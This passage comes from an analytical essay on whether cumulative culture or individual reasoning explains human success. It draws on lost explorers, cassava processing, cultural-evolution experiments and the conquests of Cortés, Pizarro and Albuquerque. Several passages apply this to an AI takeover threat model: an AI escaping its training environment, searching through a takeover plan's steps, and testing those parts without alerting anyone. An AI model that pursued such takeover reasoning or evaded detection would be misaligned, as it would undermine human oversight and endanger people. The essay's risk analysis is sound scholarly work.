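Boyd, Richerson and Henrich mentioned lead in 2011 as a possible aggravating factor, but the evidence for it has since weakened. The food tins had lead solder, and early tests found high levels of lead in the men's bones. Swanston and colleagues used X-ray imaging to map the lead in bones and teeth, parts of which form at different times of life. If the men had absorbed most of it on the voyage, those who lived until 1848 should have had more than those who died in the first winter, but the two groups looked alike. The pattern also resembled that in bones from a Navy cemetery in Antigua. The study used bones from only thirteen people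 in all, and its method showed only relative amounts of lead. *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead* (2014), which modelled the whole crew from seven skeletons, allows that the men with the most lead may have suffered significant harm while others felt little or nothing.

There is good evidence that the men starved at the end. Inuit witnesses described thin men and signs of cannibalism, and the University of Waterloo's *DNA matches identify four more sailors from Franklin expedition* reports that the body of James Fitzjames, captain of the *Erebus*, was cannibalised. The remains of the four sailors the university's researchers identified most recently show no signs of cannibalism.

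The size of Crozier's party and the distance it had to travel made survival harder. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, but also describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and its people lived in small groups. Prospect's *Glorious failures* puts the river Crozier was aiming for 200 miles away and the nearest settlement 300 miles beyond it. Only sledge parties that lived off the land had covered such distances. Crozier's men had guns and plenty of ammunition, but there was little to shoot in April. Inuit later told searchers that several families had met a party of the sailors on the south-west coast, given them some seal meat and moved on. A few families could hardly have fed so many people for long.

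Henrich puts more of the blame on Franklin's attitude. In the Maclean's piece *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, he says the men died because Franklin thought the Inuit were "ignorant savages" and would not consult them. The expedition left hardly any written record of its last two years, so there is no way to know whether Franklin refused to ask. He had good reason to value such help, because in 1821 the Yellowknives, a Dene people, had saved him from starvation on an overland expedition that killed about half his party. Franklin also died before the worst of the crisis, on a ship far out on the ice.

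Lack of know-how is still part of this explanation. Ringed seals lived near the ships, but Park and Stenton judge that British sailors were quite incapable of hunting them at their breathing holes. A crew with this skill would have had fresh meat nearby. Earlier Navy crews had managed without it because they could hunt on land, which was not possible where Franklin's crews were.

A much better reasoner on the *Erebus* might have made up for some of this. A seal hunter knows the same day whether he has caught anything, so more than a hundred men, with carpenters and metal tools, could have tried one method after another for over a year. Burke's three starving men could not do that with nardoo. A good planner might also have sent a few fit men to look for the Netsilik in 1847. Nobody on board could have deduced the eastern strait from a chart that showed land there, or discovered thiamine.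 But the Navy already knew that fresh meat kept crews healthy, so a better reasoner would have had strong grounds to make getting it the first priority.

### Strain in Darien and the Norse in Greenland

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a similar case in the tropics. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the forests of Darien, in Panama, to survey a canal route. He ignored the advice of the Cuna who lived there. When the party's fishhook broke, the men could not make a working replacement, and their attempts at spears, weirs and canoes also failed. They fired guns to signal each other, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the trees as the low notes of Cuna drums do. They repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Six died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

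The broken fishhook supports Henrich's case for culture, because a hook seems easy to invent. But 21 of the 27 survived without learning to live well in the forest. They ate mostly palm nuts, which ruined their teeth and digestion but kept them alive until help came.

Strain's party spent too little time in Darien to learn much from anyone, but the Norse farmers who settled Greenland around 985 had far longer. The Thule people, ancestors of today's Inuit, had reached the outer fjords of the Norse settlements by the fourteenth century, probably to trade. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) describes objects that passed between the two groups: a chess piece found among Inuit remains and an Inuit hunting implement found in the Norse Eastern Settlement. Yet the Norse never adopted the harpoon, and archaeologists have found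 no Inuit-style sealskin clothing on their farms.

The Norse did change how they lived. As the climate cooled from the mid-thirteenth century, the marine share of their diet rose from about 40% to about 80%. They probably hunted seals with methods they had brought with them, driving the animals with boats, netting them and clubbing them during the spring migration. On farms they replaced many cattle with hardier goats, and they wove warmer cloth. Jackson and colleagues argue that they kept adjusting an imported way of farming because children learned their skills on the farm, and cattle and churches gave people status. Icelandic annals also mention killings by Inuit, though there is little archaeological evidence for them. Hostility would have made the Inuit unlikely to teach the Norse how to wait at a seal's breathing hole, and a harpoon is of little use to someone who has never seen this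 done.

Harpoons might not have saved the settlements, which lasted more than 400 years and disappeared in the fifteenth century. European merchants had found walrus ivory elsewhere, and ships had almost stopped coming. Still, the case shows that people can live near others with valuable know-how for generations without acquiring it. An AI might have no farm or church to protect and so copy more readily, but it would still need people willing to let it watch.

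### Outsiders who survived

All these stories are famous because they ended badly. Henrich told Maclean's that he has "a library of these things", but nobody can learn from a collection of disasters how often outsiders fail. The Navy's other Arctic expeditions are a better guide, since Park and Stenton counted the deaths on voyages that mostly went well. Nearly all of those men came home without living as the Inuit did, because they brought a great deal of inherited know-how of their own, in the form of strong ships, stoves, preserved food and lemon juice, and left before their supplies ran out. Their survival counts against the claim that outsiders always need local knowledge, but it doesn't support the idea that people can manage without any inherited knowledge.

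People who lost most of their equipment are a harder test. In 1743 four Russian walrus hunters lost their ship off Svalbard, an archipelago with no native people to learn from. They had a musket with twelve charges, an axe, a knife and little else. When the powder ran out, they made spears from driftwood and scraps of iron, killed a polar bear and strung a bow with its tendons. Scurvy killed one of them, and a passing ship picked up the other three after six years. The men invented a good deal, but they came from the White Sea coast, where people hunted in the Arctic for a living, and they already knew what they needed to make.

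Ada Blackjack started with less experience. She was an Iñupiaq woman from Alaska who had grown up largely among missionaries and had never learned to hunt. In 1921 she went to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, as seamstress to four men whose backer believed anyone who knew how could live off the Arctic. Ice stopped the relief ship the next summer. In January 1923 three of the men set out across the ice for help and vanished, and the fourth, Lorne Knight, fell ill with scurvy. Blackjack nursed him until he died in June. She taught herself to trap foxes and shoot birds and seals, and she was alive when a ship arrived in August. But she had the men's rifles and traps, and she could already sew skins, a skill Amundsen had to learn from the Netsilik. She was alone only in summer, when food was easiest to find.

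These survivors considerably weaken the inference from lost explorers when the task is to stay alive for a few years with some tools and relevant experience. Ordinary people sometimes manage that without a local teacher, so a much better reasoner should manage it more often. But none of these survivors had to rebuild a whole technology, such as Inuit clothing or the kayak, from scratch.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, whom Boyd and colleagues discuss alongside Franklin, provide evidence on that harder task. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They remembered these tools but could not make them, even though fish were plentiful in the streams and their population was falling.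 Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew.

They were at home, had a lifetime of related skills, and knew that the missing tools were possible, so their failure is stronger evidence than that of any stranded sailor. But selection bias affects this evidence too, because if another small group had lost its kayaks and reinvented them within five years, visiting explorers probably would not have recorded the gap.

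## Techniques that work without being understood: cassava, bows and wheels

Lost explorers lacked techniques that local people had, but Henrich claims that local people often do not know why their own techniques work either. If he is right, a tradition can contain solutions that none of its members could have reasoned out or could explain. His best-known example is the preparation of bitter cassava. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern among bow makers in Tanzania and students in laboratories.

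### How bitter cassava becomes safe

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that people first domesticated in South America. Bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, a compound of sugar and cyanide, and an enzyme that can split it. Grating the root breaks its cells, so the enzyme reaches the linamarin and the pulp gives off hydrogen cyanide. This poison dissolves in water and boils at about 26°C, so washing, heating and waiting all help remove it.

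The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon do all of these things. Women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp, and separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and they let the starch and fibre stand for a couple of days before baking them into bread. Mercier and Morin report in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it fell every time until almost none remained. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

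A large dose of cyanide makes people ill within hours, but small doses cause harm slowly. The body turns cyanide into a substance that makes it harder for the thyroid to take up iodine, and over months or years this can cause a goitre, a swelling of the neck. Long exposure can also harm the nerves. Someone who develops a goitre after thousands of meals has little reason to blame cassava bread, especially if the neighbours eat the same bread and stay well. The harm from nardoo was hard to trace for the same reason, though it took only weeks.

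In Henrich's account, the early steps of preparing cassava remove the bitterness and most of the cyanide but leave traces of poison. A cook who skipped the last step as an experiment would save two days, and the bread would taste fine and make nobody sick that day. Tukanoans, he writes, "would have rarely, if ever, seen anyone get cyanide poisoning, because the techniques work". Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited practice over their own intuition and experience.

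### Taste, hunger and the comparison with Africa

Mercier and Morin agree that one person would have trouble inventing the whole process. But they think people have obvious reasons for the laborious early steps, because raw bitter cassava tastes unpleasant and makes people violently ill. They emailed Dufour to find out whether the final wait also had an obvious benefit. She replied that the delay lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. Many bakers elsewhere leave dough overnight for the same reason, and the wait takes time but no effort.

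Mercier and Morin admit that this does not settle the matter, since Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up eating it. They suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from several cultures. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, restate Henrich's point that harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste. This does not answer the objection, because people only have to like the sourness, and the cyanide escapes while they wait for it to develop. The last step would still be causally opaque, since people would not be doing it to remove poison, but they would have their own reason for doing it and would not need to take it on trust.

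The Portuguese brought cassava to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian processing methods, and cassava poisoning is still a public health problem there. Henrich takes this as evidence that people do not easily reinvent the process. Commenters on Benquo's LessWrong post *Reason isn't magic* (2019) offered other explanations. DirectedEvolution suggested that people whose ancestors ate cassava for thousands of years may have evolved to cope better with cyanide, but called the idea purely conjectural. The same commenter thought that Amazonian societies may have been better at avoiding the shortages that tempt people to cut corners. Fiddler favoured the view that processing is a trade-off, and that some peoples put a higher value on the time it takes. Fiddler also warned that the theory that reason fails at such problems was probably invented to explain the cassava story, so its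 fit with the story is weak evidence for it.

DirectedEvolution also argued that the danger is easy to spot, citing an outbreak in which people became dizzy and vomited four to six hours after a meal. That is acute poisoning, which Henrich does not claim is hard to notice. Mercier made the same distinction when a reader of his post brought up an outbreak of paralysis that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in Mozambique in 1981. People there processed cassava for three days, and everybody knew this was necessary, although nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed, and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

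The outbreak partly supports Henrich. The technique had worked so well that the farmers had never seen the disease it prevented, so they could not weigh the danger against their hunger. But the outbreak weakens the comparison with Africa, because these farmers knew the technique and gave it up out of poverty. It also shows that an outsider can trace the source of a disease that local people had never seen, as Rosling did, although he already suspected poisoning. He still needed to learn what they had been selling and eating that year, information that no medical textbook contained.

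### How a theory shortens the search

Trial and error can be hopeless for one person. Suppose a technique has ten steps, each with three options, such as soaking for an hour, a day or three days, and only one combination works. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. If the maker learns only at the end whether the product is good, a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. At one attempt a day, trying them all would take 162 years.

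If the maker can judge each step separately, they can try up to three options for the first step, keep the one that works and go on to the next. This takes at most 3 × 10 = 30 trials, or one month. An eleventh step would add only three trials to this total, but it would triple the number needed when the maker can judge only the finished product.

A causal theory, meaning an account of what affects what, can bring the large number down towards the small one. A cook who knows that broken cells release the poison can reject any option that leaves the root whole. If the theory rules out one option at every step, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. If it settles seven of the steps, 3³ = 27 combinations of the other three remain. It may also show that the first five steps do not affect the last five. If each half then has its own test, the maker needs at most 3⁵ = 243 trials for each.

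| What the maker has | Trials needed at most |
|---|---|
| A test of the finished product only | 59,049 |
| Also a theory that eliminates one option per step | 1,024 |
| Also a theory that splits the steps into two halves, with a test for each | 486 |
| Also a theory that settles seven steps | 27 |
| A separate test for every step | 30 |
| A working recipe to copy | 1 |

A theory can also supply a better test. Someone who knows that the poison is cyanide can measure it after each step, as Dufour did, instead of waiting to see who falls ill. That cuts the search from 59,049 combinations to 30 trials.

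A theory can also be wrong. Suppose the maker rules out one option at each of ten steps, and is 95% sure each time that the option is wrong. The chance that the working combination survives all ten eliminations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the maker could try all 1,024 remaining combinations without success. Slow feedback makes the search longer. If harm takes ten years to appear, 30 trials run one after another take 300 years. Reasoning can therefore replace inherited trial and error where there is a sound theory or a quick way to test the parts separately, but without either, even an excellent reasoner faces a very long search.

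With most real techniques, unlike this example, a partly correct version is better than nothing. Someone who inherits a mediocre recipe can change one step at a time. If the recipe has ten steps and each has two alternatives, there are only 20 such changes to try, and the next generation can start from the best of them. A tradition can improve a great deal this way without any theory, as long as a slightly better version gives a noticeably better result.

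Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, examined what happens when that condition fails. They give the example of a Windsor knot, where getting nine of ten moves right does not produce a mostly correct knot. In their experiment, 80 students at the University of Birmingham designed arrowheads on a computer and went on simulated hunts. Height, width and thickness each had one very good setting and one fairly good one. For half the students, the score rose gradually as they approached a good setting. For the other half, it rose only when they were very close.

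Among the 20 students who worked alone, those with gradual feedback scored about 119 points more on the last hunt, out of 1,000. Among the other 60, who could copy from five demonstrators, the gap was only about 50 points, and it largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the demonstrators. Copying therefore made up for poor feedback. But the demonstrators were artificial, and the researchers had made sure that one of them reached the best design, so the result shows how useful it is to copy an existing answer but doesn't show how people find one.

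### Wheels that improve faster than their makers' understanding

A better-known experiment tested whether a technology can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi had students in Lille adjust a wheel to roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could be set in twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

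The experiment had 140 students in 28 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two wheels, with their speeds, to the next person in the chain. In half the chains, students also passed on a written theory. In the 14 chains without theories, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to about 146 at the end of the fifth's. The fastest possible wheel went at about 154.

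After their turn, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, while guessing would give about 3.3. Passing on theories did not noticeably speed up the improvement. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

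In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon explain why they suspected that the test could underestimate understanding. Its third answer, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to come up equally often might choose it a third of the time and lose marks however much they understood. The Lyon team built its own wheel, removed that answer and added a comparison group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

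Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels again got faster. Scores on the pairs of wheels rose only slightly and had no connection with speed, even without the "no difference" answer. But the participants' written theories, which the researchers marked for accuracy, improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the comparison test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare them. But the link between theories and speed does not prove that understanding made the wheels faster, because people who inherited fast wheels also had better examples from which to form a theory.

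The students in Lille also had some understanding of what they were doing. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin points out that they avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed. He adds that an imperfect understanding of a technology is still some understanding. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that people can improve a device well beyond what they can explain, but poor evidence that they can do so with no understanding at all.

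### What Hadza bow makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania have more at stake in their bows than students who play with a wheel for half an hour. They get most of their meat with bows, and more than 95% of the men own one. Boys as young as three start to imitate their elders' bow making. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Robert Boyd, studied what the hunters understood about their bows.

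Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes would affect the noise of the bow or the speed of the arrow. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw. They also asked about the brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow.

*The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* reports that the bow makers understood some mechanical trade-offs but not others, and that some important design choices seemed to reflect cultural norms. Older men did not understand more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert on how bows work. So a lifetime of making and using bows, with quick feedback from every shot, apparently did not teach the men more about how they work. A man who makes only the usual kind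 of bow may never see what happens when the brace height changes.

But interviews reveal only what people can put into words. A bow maker with tacit knowledge might adjust a bow correctly by feel and still give the wrong answer to a question about brace height. The interviews also cannot show what earlier bow makers understood when they developed the design. In the LessWrong discussion, DirectedEvolution suggests that an oral tradition may preserve a procedure long after people have forgotten the reasons for it. Harris himself says that complete understanding is not necessary, but that some features of Hadza bows and arrows were more likely to go with causal knowledge.

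### How much reasoning adds

The wheel and bow studies measured understanding but did not vary the ability to reason. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) varied it by comparing people with computer programs that chose at random. In the study, 300 students at Arizona State University played a game in which the goal was to build a totem pole. Players started with six materials and combined up to four at a time to try to make something new, such as a stone tool. They could use new items in further combinations, and had to make at least eight innovations before they had a log to build with. There were 209 possible combinations at the start and 1,000 after four discoveries.

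Each player had 45 minutes. Of the 60 who played alone, 18% built a totem pole, compared with 87% of those in groups of six who could see how the others had made things. The random programs almost never built one.

| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 |

Seeing others' discoveries doubled the programs' score but multiplied the students' score by eight. Reasoning helped groups much more than individuals, presumably because the students could learn general lessons from one another's successes. Still, even a lone student did better on average than a group of six programs. The students did not search at random even on their first move, when the 60 solitary players together tried only 20 of the 209 combinations.

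The students also needed to see how others had made things. When group members saw only the finished items, their average score fell to 654 and none beat the best solitary player. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of people who learned to make baskets, likewise says that working backwards from a finished object is plausible for simple tools but "increasingly implausible" for causally opaque ones. Derex and Boyd also found that groups of six did about as well when split into three pairs with limited contact, and every player in that arrangement built a totem pole. They expect reasoning to help less with a more opaque task, such as making a kayak. Players of the totem game could use what they already knew about axes and stones.

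A group of six has six times as many working minutes as one person, so the comparison favours groups. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) corrected for this with 570 participants and the same game in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*. Some people played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others played in groups or in chains of four, where each person played one session and inherited the previous player's recipes. For the same total playing time, the people who played alone did best, and after 100 minutes they were about 285 points ahead of the chains.

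The reason was practice. By the fourth session, returning players needed only 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had already discovered, while newcomers at the same point in a chain needed 8.7. Derex and colleagues caution that the comparison gives the individuals far more experience, and that no laboratory can test what one person could achieve in a lifetime without culture. Still, the result suggests that traditions have an advantage partly because human lives are short and people can work only for so long. A single mind that never had to relearn its skills would avoid some of the loss that occurs between human generations, but it would still need time to make the discoveries.

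### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

These experiments bear on two theories of human evolution. Pinker's view that general intelligence let humans spread across the planet is part of the "cognitive niche" theory. According to Arizona State University's summary, this theory holds that innovations usually appear and improve within one lifetime, and that people need to understand cause and effect both to invent them and to pass them on. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich instead describe a "cultural niche", in which useful practices build up and combine over generations, often without their users knowing why they work.

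The theories differ less than their names suggest. Richerson and Boyd give individual intelligence a key role in creating new ideas and choosing between old ones. In their account, invention matters most when a good practice is new and rare, and copying becomes more powerful once people have several versions to compare. They claim that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can produce better adaptations than "any single genius could invent". Supporters of the cognitive niche theory accept that people have traditions. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence or tradition contributes more, and the answer depends partly on how hard a technique is to understand and how soon its users see the results.

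In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to Henrich's view but find important parts of it vague. Henrich says humans are special because of "cultural learning", in which they actively seek information from others. But young rats do something similar. Before their first solid meal, they look for a feeding adult and then eat the same food. Henrich would hardly want to count this as the secret of human success.

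Clarke and Heyes also ask why good designs should spread more than bad ones. If people recognise a better hammer and choose to copy it, their own judgement explains much of the improvement. Henrich wants to avoid this answer because he thinks culture is smarter than its members. Clarke and Heyes suggest he could instead say that people tend to copy those who are older or more prestigious, who may also tend to have better tools. This link only has to hold on average, but it sometimes fails, as when a basketball star advertises insurance.

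They also ask why Henrich treats the ability to learn from others as innate. If culture can produce complicated tools, it might also produce ways of thinking, which children pick up from the people around them. That would make it harder to credit human success to either reasoning or culture alone. Written arithmetic and controlled experiments, for example, are ways of reasoning well that people learn from earlier generations. Benquo similarly argues in the LessWrong thread that science and mathematics almost never work as institutions without knowledge that accumulates over time.

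### What chemistry and physics change

These studies support a moderate version of premise 1, the claim that human power comes mainly from cumulative culture. People keep and improve techniques that they only partly understand, and groups that share discoveries achieve far more in the same time than individuals. But sharing is productive in large part because people can reason. The studies give no good reason to doubt that human culture would have advanced faster if people had reasoned much better, or that it would not have got far if they had reasoned much worse.

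These examples are even weaker evidence about the limits of an AI, because the people in them lacked tools that an AI could have. A computer program that contains the laws of motion could calculate the speed of all 20,736 wheels in seconds, without building any. The students in Lille who had a background in physics or engineering scored no better on the test than the others, but they were judging by eye and had no chance to do the calculation.

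Mechanics also explains how brace height affects arrow speed. A larger gap between the string and the grip shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow leaves more slowly. With cassava, a chemist can predict that grating, washing and waiting will lower the cyanide, and can check with test paper by the next day. To learn this without chemistry, a Tukanoan cook would have needed years and a careful record of who ate what.

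Such an AI would still be relying on inherited knowledge rather than pure reasoning, because chemistry and mechanics are also products of cumulative culture. Far more people contributed to them than to any recipe for bread. Their advantage is that one general theory can replace many separate recipes and can also apply to materials that no tradition has dealt with. An AI that had learned these sciences would be in a very different position from Wills, who had no way to discover an enzyme in 1861, even if he had reasoned perfectly.

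General theories leave gaps that only measurement can fill. A bow depends on the particular piece of wood, and cassava varieties contain very different amounts of poison. For an AI trying to take over, the gaps would be harder to fill in the parts of the plan that depend on people. No theory predicts how a given general or government will react as reliably as mechanics predicts the speed of a wheel. If a plan needed ten such reactions to go right and the AI learned only at the end whether it had worked, the AI would be searching among something like the 59,049 combinations. It could shorten the search by testing the parts separately, if it could do so without alerting anyone.

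## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: conquest with little local knowledge

The explorers at Cooper Creek and in the Arctic only had to stay alive. In the early sixteenth century, small parties of Spanish and Portuguese soldiers tried to rule the people they met in places they knew very little about, and some succeeded within a few years. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI could do something similar.

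Kokotajlo's three conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and often fought their own countrymen. He used them to answer a view he had heard from Grace and others, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors had better technology and political skill than their opponents, though he thinks not by much. They also started with "very little data about the world" and learned the important facts as they went. Kokotajlo thinks an AI that broke out of its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its makers could likewise be dangerous if it learned and reasoned well.

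If he is right, premise 2 is doubtful, because the Aztecs and Incas owed their strength to know-how built up over centuries, and newcomers with almost none of it overpowered them.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of about 200,000. Cortés had left Cuba without the governor's permission and risked arrest if he went back. In July he sent one ship to Spain with news of what he had found and scuttled the rest so that his men could not leave. He left a garrison at Veracruz to meet any ships that came, and took several local chiefs hostage so that nobody would attack the garrison or cut off its food.

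In September he entered Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first. According to his letters, which the historian Camilla Townsend quotes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), he burned more than ten of their villages, one of which had over 3,000 houses. The Tlaxcalans then made peace and joined him. In November the emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, together with many hundreds of Tlaxcalans.

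Cortés told the king of Spain that he arrested Moctezuma a week later and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Kokotajlo's summary follows this version, but Townsend doubts it because the Spaniards depended on their hosts for every meal and could not have seized the emperor without causing chaos. Cortés also had a legal motive for the story, because the king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or lost a just war. Townsend dates Moctezuma's arrest to about April 1520, when Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, won over most of Narváez's 900 men and defeated the rest.

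Meanwhile, the Spaniards in the capital massacred Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned but soon had to fight his way out along the causeways. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early the next year.

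On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. By AI Impacts' figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies took part in the final assault, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army or less. The army faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Cortés's 13 boats on the lake mattered a great deal, because an enemy who held the lake and the causeways could starve Tenochtitlan. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* explains that the lake water was unsafe to drink, so the city had to bring in drinking water as well as much of its food. Tenochtitlan fell in August.

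### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who said he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. He installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

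Afonso de Albuquerque aimed instead to control the Indian Ocean's trade by seizing its main ports. He helped the Portuguese king make this plan and had largely carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon, but Portuguese ships were better. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that these ships could sail against the monsoon, which blows one way for half the year and the other way for the rest. This let the Portuguese move at times when local fleets, which sailed with the wind, could not.

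### Where the local knowledge came from

Cortés could talk to people in central Mexico only because of two interpreters he found on the way. Jerónimo de Aguilar was a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck and spent about eight years among the Maya of Yucatán. Malintzin, also known as Malinche, was an enslaved young woman whom a defeated Maya town gave to the Spaniards. She spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Until Malintzin learned Spanish, Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, Aguilar spoke Maya to her, and she spoke Nahuatl to the people they met.

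Townsend writes that Cortés quickly learned what he most needed to know through interpreters. The Aztecs had the strongest army in the land, they made other cities choose between tribute and war, and many of those cities hated them. This was enough to suggest turning the subject peoples against their rulers. This strategy required no knowledge of farming, and Cortés could act on it within weeks.

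The Tlaxcalans supplied much of the rest. According to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, they provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe place to retreat to, and knowledge of the terrain and of how the Aztecs fought. While a guest in Tenochtitlan, Cortés also consulted Moctezuma's mapmakers and sent men to look at the surrounding towns. Like Amundsen with the Netsilik, he relied on people who knew the place, but he mostly had them use their knowledge for him and learned little of it himself.

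While Pizarro held Atahualpa captive, he also did not have to know how to govern the Andes, because Atahualpa's officials still obeyed their ruler. After the conquests, the Spaniards kept many local lords in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so they could use institutions that they did not understand well and could not have built.

All this help could be withdrawn. When the people of Tenochtitlan stopped supplying food, the Spaniards' horses ate the straw mats off the floors. Moctezuma lost despite having by far the best local knowledge. He had kept watch on the coast since 1517, his painters recorded the number of Cortés's men, horses and boats, and he received constant reports as the Spaniards advanced. But he knew almost nothing about where they came from. According to one later account, he asked priests and sages to search their libraries for any mention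 of such people, and they found none.

### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo argues that Spanish equipment cannot fully explain the conquest. In his thought experiment, Cortés gives his equipment to 500 warriors from the region, trains them until they have mastered it, and leaves. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards also had "strategic and diplomatic cunning", and that they got it from experience.

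The Aztecs captured some Spanish weapons and quickly put the lances to use. They apparently made captured crossbowmen shoot at the Spaniards or give lessons, but the bolts went astray. They also captured a cannon, but they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use it, so they sank it in the lake. In Peru, according to one of the histories reviewed in Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. These episodes show that equipment is worth little without the relevant know-how. They don't test Kokotajlo's case, because his warriors already have the training.

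His warriors might fail for reasons unrelated to cunning. No ships would bring them more powder and horses, and they would have caught smallpox. They also could not claim to speak for a powerful king overseas, as Cortés did, a claim that helped him get a hearing.

Locals with Cortés's equipment might have done just as well, especially Tlaxcalans with an army behind them. Gardiner argues that the Aztecs ruled loosely and relied on their subjects' belief that nobody could beat them. Tlaxcala was too small to invade a united empire, but it became a serious threat once that belief collapsed and subject cities changed sides. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel, guns and a few horses might have had the same effect as the Spanish. When a commenter stressed Spain's large lead in military technology, Kokotajlo himself said he "could be convinced" that locals with Cortés's equipment would have done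 as well.

The size of the Spaniards' technological lead is also disputed. Townsend considers it so large that some European expedition was bound to conquer the Aztecs eventually. In the open, the Spaniards were nearly invincible. During the campaign after their expulsion, they fought for several weeks before Cortés lost his first man. Kokotajlo replied in a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. Both descriptions can be true, since the Spaniards were strongest on open ground and weakest on causeways and in gorges. But if Townsend is right about the gap, Mexico is a poor precedent for an AI that is only slightly ahead.

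### Disease

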